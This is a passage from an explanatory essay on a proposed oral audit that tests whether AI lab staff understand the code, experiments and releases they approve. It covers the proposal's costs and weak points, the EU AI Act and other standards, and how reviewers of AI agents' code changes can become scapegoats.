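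The auditors study the code, the results and the history of decisions before they tell anyone about the audit. They call a meeting at short notice so that people can't easily learn the material beforehand. The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Participants may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

The required depth depends on the subject.

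| Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Design, how the code behaves, how the team did the work | Thorough understanding, including how the code can fail |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| Why the model behaves as it does inside | No more than the field as a whole knows |

At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the proposal, but it doesn't have to be the same person for every aspect. This standard seems reasonable because it requires much more than a signature, but nobody has to remember every line.

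Suppose an auditor puts these questions to a team that has built a program to test many versions of a model and pass the best one to other teams. The program ranks the versions on a combined score for accuracy, safety and regression tests (which check that things that used to work still do). The auditor asks what happens when a test run stops early, and the team lead says the program leaves that run out. The auditor asks to see where it does that, and a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs.

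A version that nobody had tested for safety could therefore have come first. Nobody in the room knows whether this ever happened, so the team fails, even though people reviewed every pull request and every automatic test passed. The lead's first answer was confident and plausible, and an auditor who stopped there would have passed the team.

The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas and sets a deadline for closing them. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the auditors confirm that somebody understands it. If a group fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases. Appealing doesn't lift the pause. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work stops until it does.

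The audit tests knowledge, not good judgement. In a second invented example, an engineer reran a benchmark after a strange result, kept the better run and couldn't justify discarding the first. He passes because he can explain what he did and what he didn't know. Bodkin and colleagues want people to admit mistakes without fear of failing the audit, but a company would need another check to catch the bad analysis.

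### What the audits would cost, and whether they would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding a failure if one contribution in ten deserved to fail. They estimate that the pilot would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the laboratory 150, or 52 hours per audit in total. The twenty reviewers from earlier sections have 600 hours a month between them, enough for 11 audits if they did nothing else, so they couldn't examine many of the 7,200 changes their agents produce in that time. But a large laboratory could easily spare the 150 hours, and would probably have more trouble finding outsiders who know enough to ask the right questions.

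No laboratory has tried the procedure, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading criteria are immature. The pilot would test whether two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time. It would not include binding pauses, so it couldn't show whether a company would delay a release because an engineer gave a bad answer.

It also couldn't show whether staff understand their work or auditors fail to notice that they don't. A team could test the auditors by planting known cases, much as it would plant faults to test reviewers. For example, it could give a few engineers one evening to study a component they hadn't built, then see whether the auditors fail them.

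Bodkin and colleagues also worry that staff would cram before the meeting. An engineer who crams understands the work by the end, which helps when it next breaks. But he didn't understand it when he approved it, and if he crams only when an audit is coming, he understands the rest of his work no better than before.

The auditors' independence is another weak point, since an auditor who needs a laboratory's money or permission has a reason not to stop its releases. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. This access would make audits easier to arrange, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

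### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand what the systems can and can't do. The design must also let those people stay aware of automation bias, overrule the systems and stop them. The article doesn't define how much understanding is enough.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and deciding who gets credit, so an agent that edits an online shop's code is unlikely to count. Even for a high-risk system, Article 14 concerns the people who supervise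 it in use and doesn't require the system's developers to have read the code.

The guidelines from OWASP and Debian apply more directly to agents' work, because they require human review of every pull request. But a project can't easily tell from its records whether a reviewer understood a change. If it can check only that a person approved, a reviewer can meet the requirement without reading the code.

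Other standards leave a similar gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues explain that its auditors check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand the systems. American bank regulators have detailed guidance on checking the models banks use, but their 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI because it is so new.

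Some older industries do test people. The United States, for example, examines nuclear reactor operators before licensing them. Bodkin and colleagues caution that such schemes cover machines whose principles engineers understand well, while nobody fully understands how an AI model works inside. This difference matters less for the audits, because they deal mainly with the code and experiments around the model, which engineers can understand if they take the time.

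### Answering for work that nobody read

Many of these rules are based on the assumption that people take more care over decisions they must answer for. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to have this effect too, and cite the study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues as experimental evidence. They overstate its findings, since making pilots accountable had no significant effect, and only those who felt accountable checked more. An engineer might well feel accountable if she knows that an auditor may question her next week, but probably won't if her name just goes on a list of approvals that nobody reads.

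Madeleine Elish, who studies people's relationships with automated systems, described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even with little control over the machine.

The twenty reviewers could easily end up in this position. If their manager wants all 360 daily changes approved, each reviewer has to sign 18 in 90 minutes. At 15 minutes per change, he can read only 6. If faults are equally common in all 18, two thirds of the faults he approves will be in the 12 changes he never opened. When one of them causes an outage, the record will show his name but not that of the manager who set the target.

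Investigators can use a reviewer's signature to find out whom to ask, but signing doesn't give him time to read 18 changes when he has time for only 6. He would need the authority to leave the other 12 unapproved without losing his bonus. Responsibility can make a reviewer more careful only if he is free to act on what he finds and to withhold approval from changes he hasn't read.

Bodkin and colleagues try to avoid scapegoating by holding the whole team responsible for understanding the work and forbidding companies to punish anyone for a bad answer in an audit. A bad answer can delay the release instead, so its managers have a reason to give people time to read. Colleagues will probably still remember who gave the answer that caused the delay.

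Financial reporting has another way to hold people responsible for more than they can check. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive of an American listed company must certify its financial reports. She can't have checked every invoice, so she also certifies that the company has controls to catch errors and that she has evaluated them. By the same logic, the manager at the shop can answer for the decision to let 240 changes merge unread every day, though not for each change. To do that properly, he would have to know how many faults the automatic checks miss and how much harm the worst of those could do.
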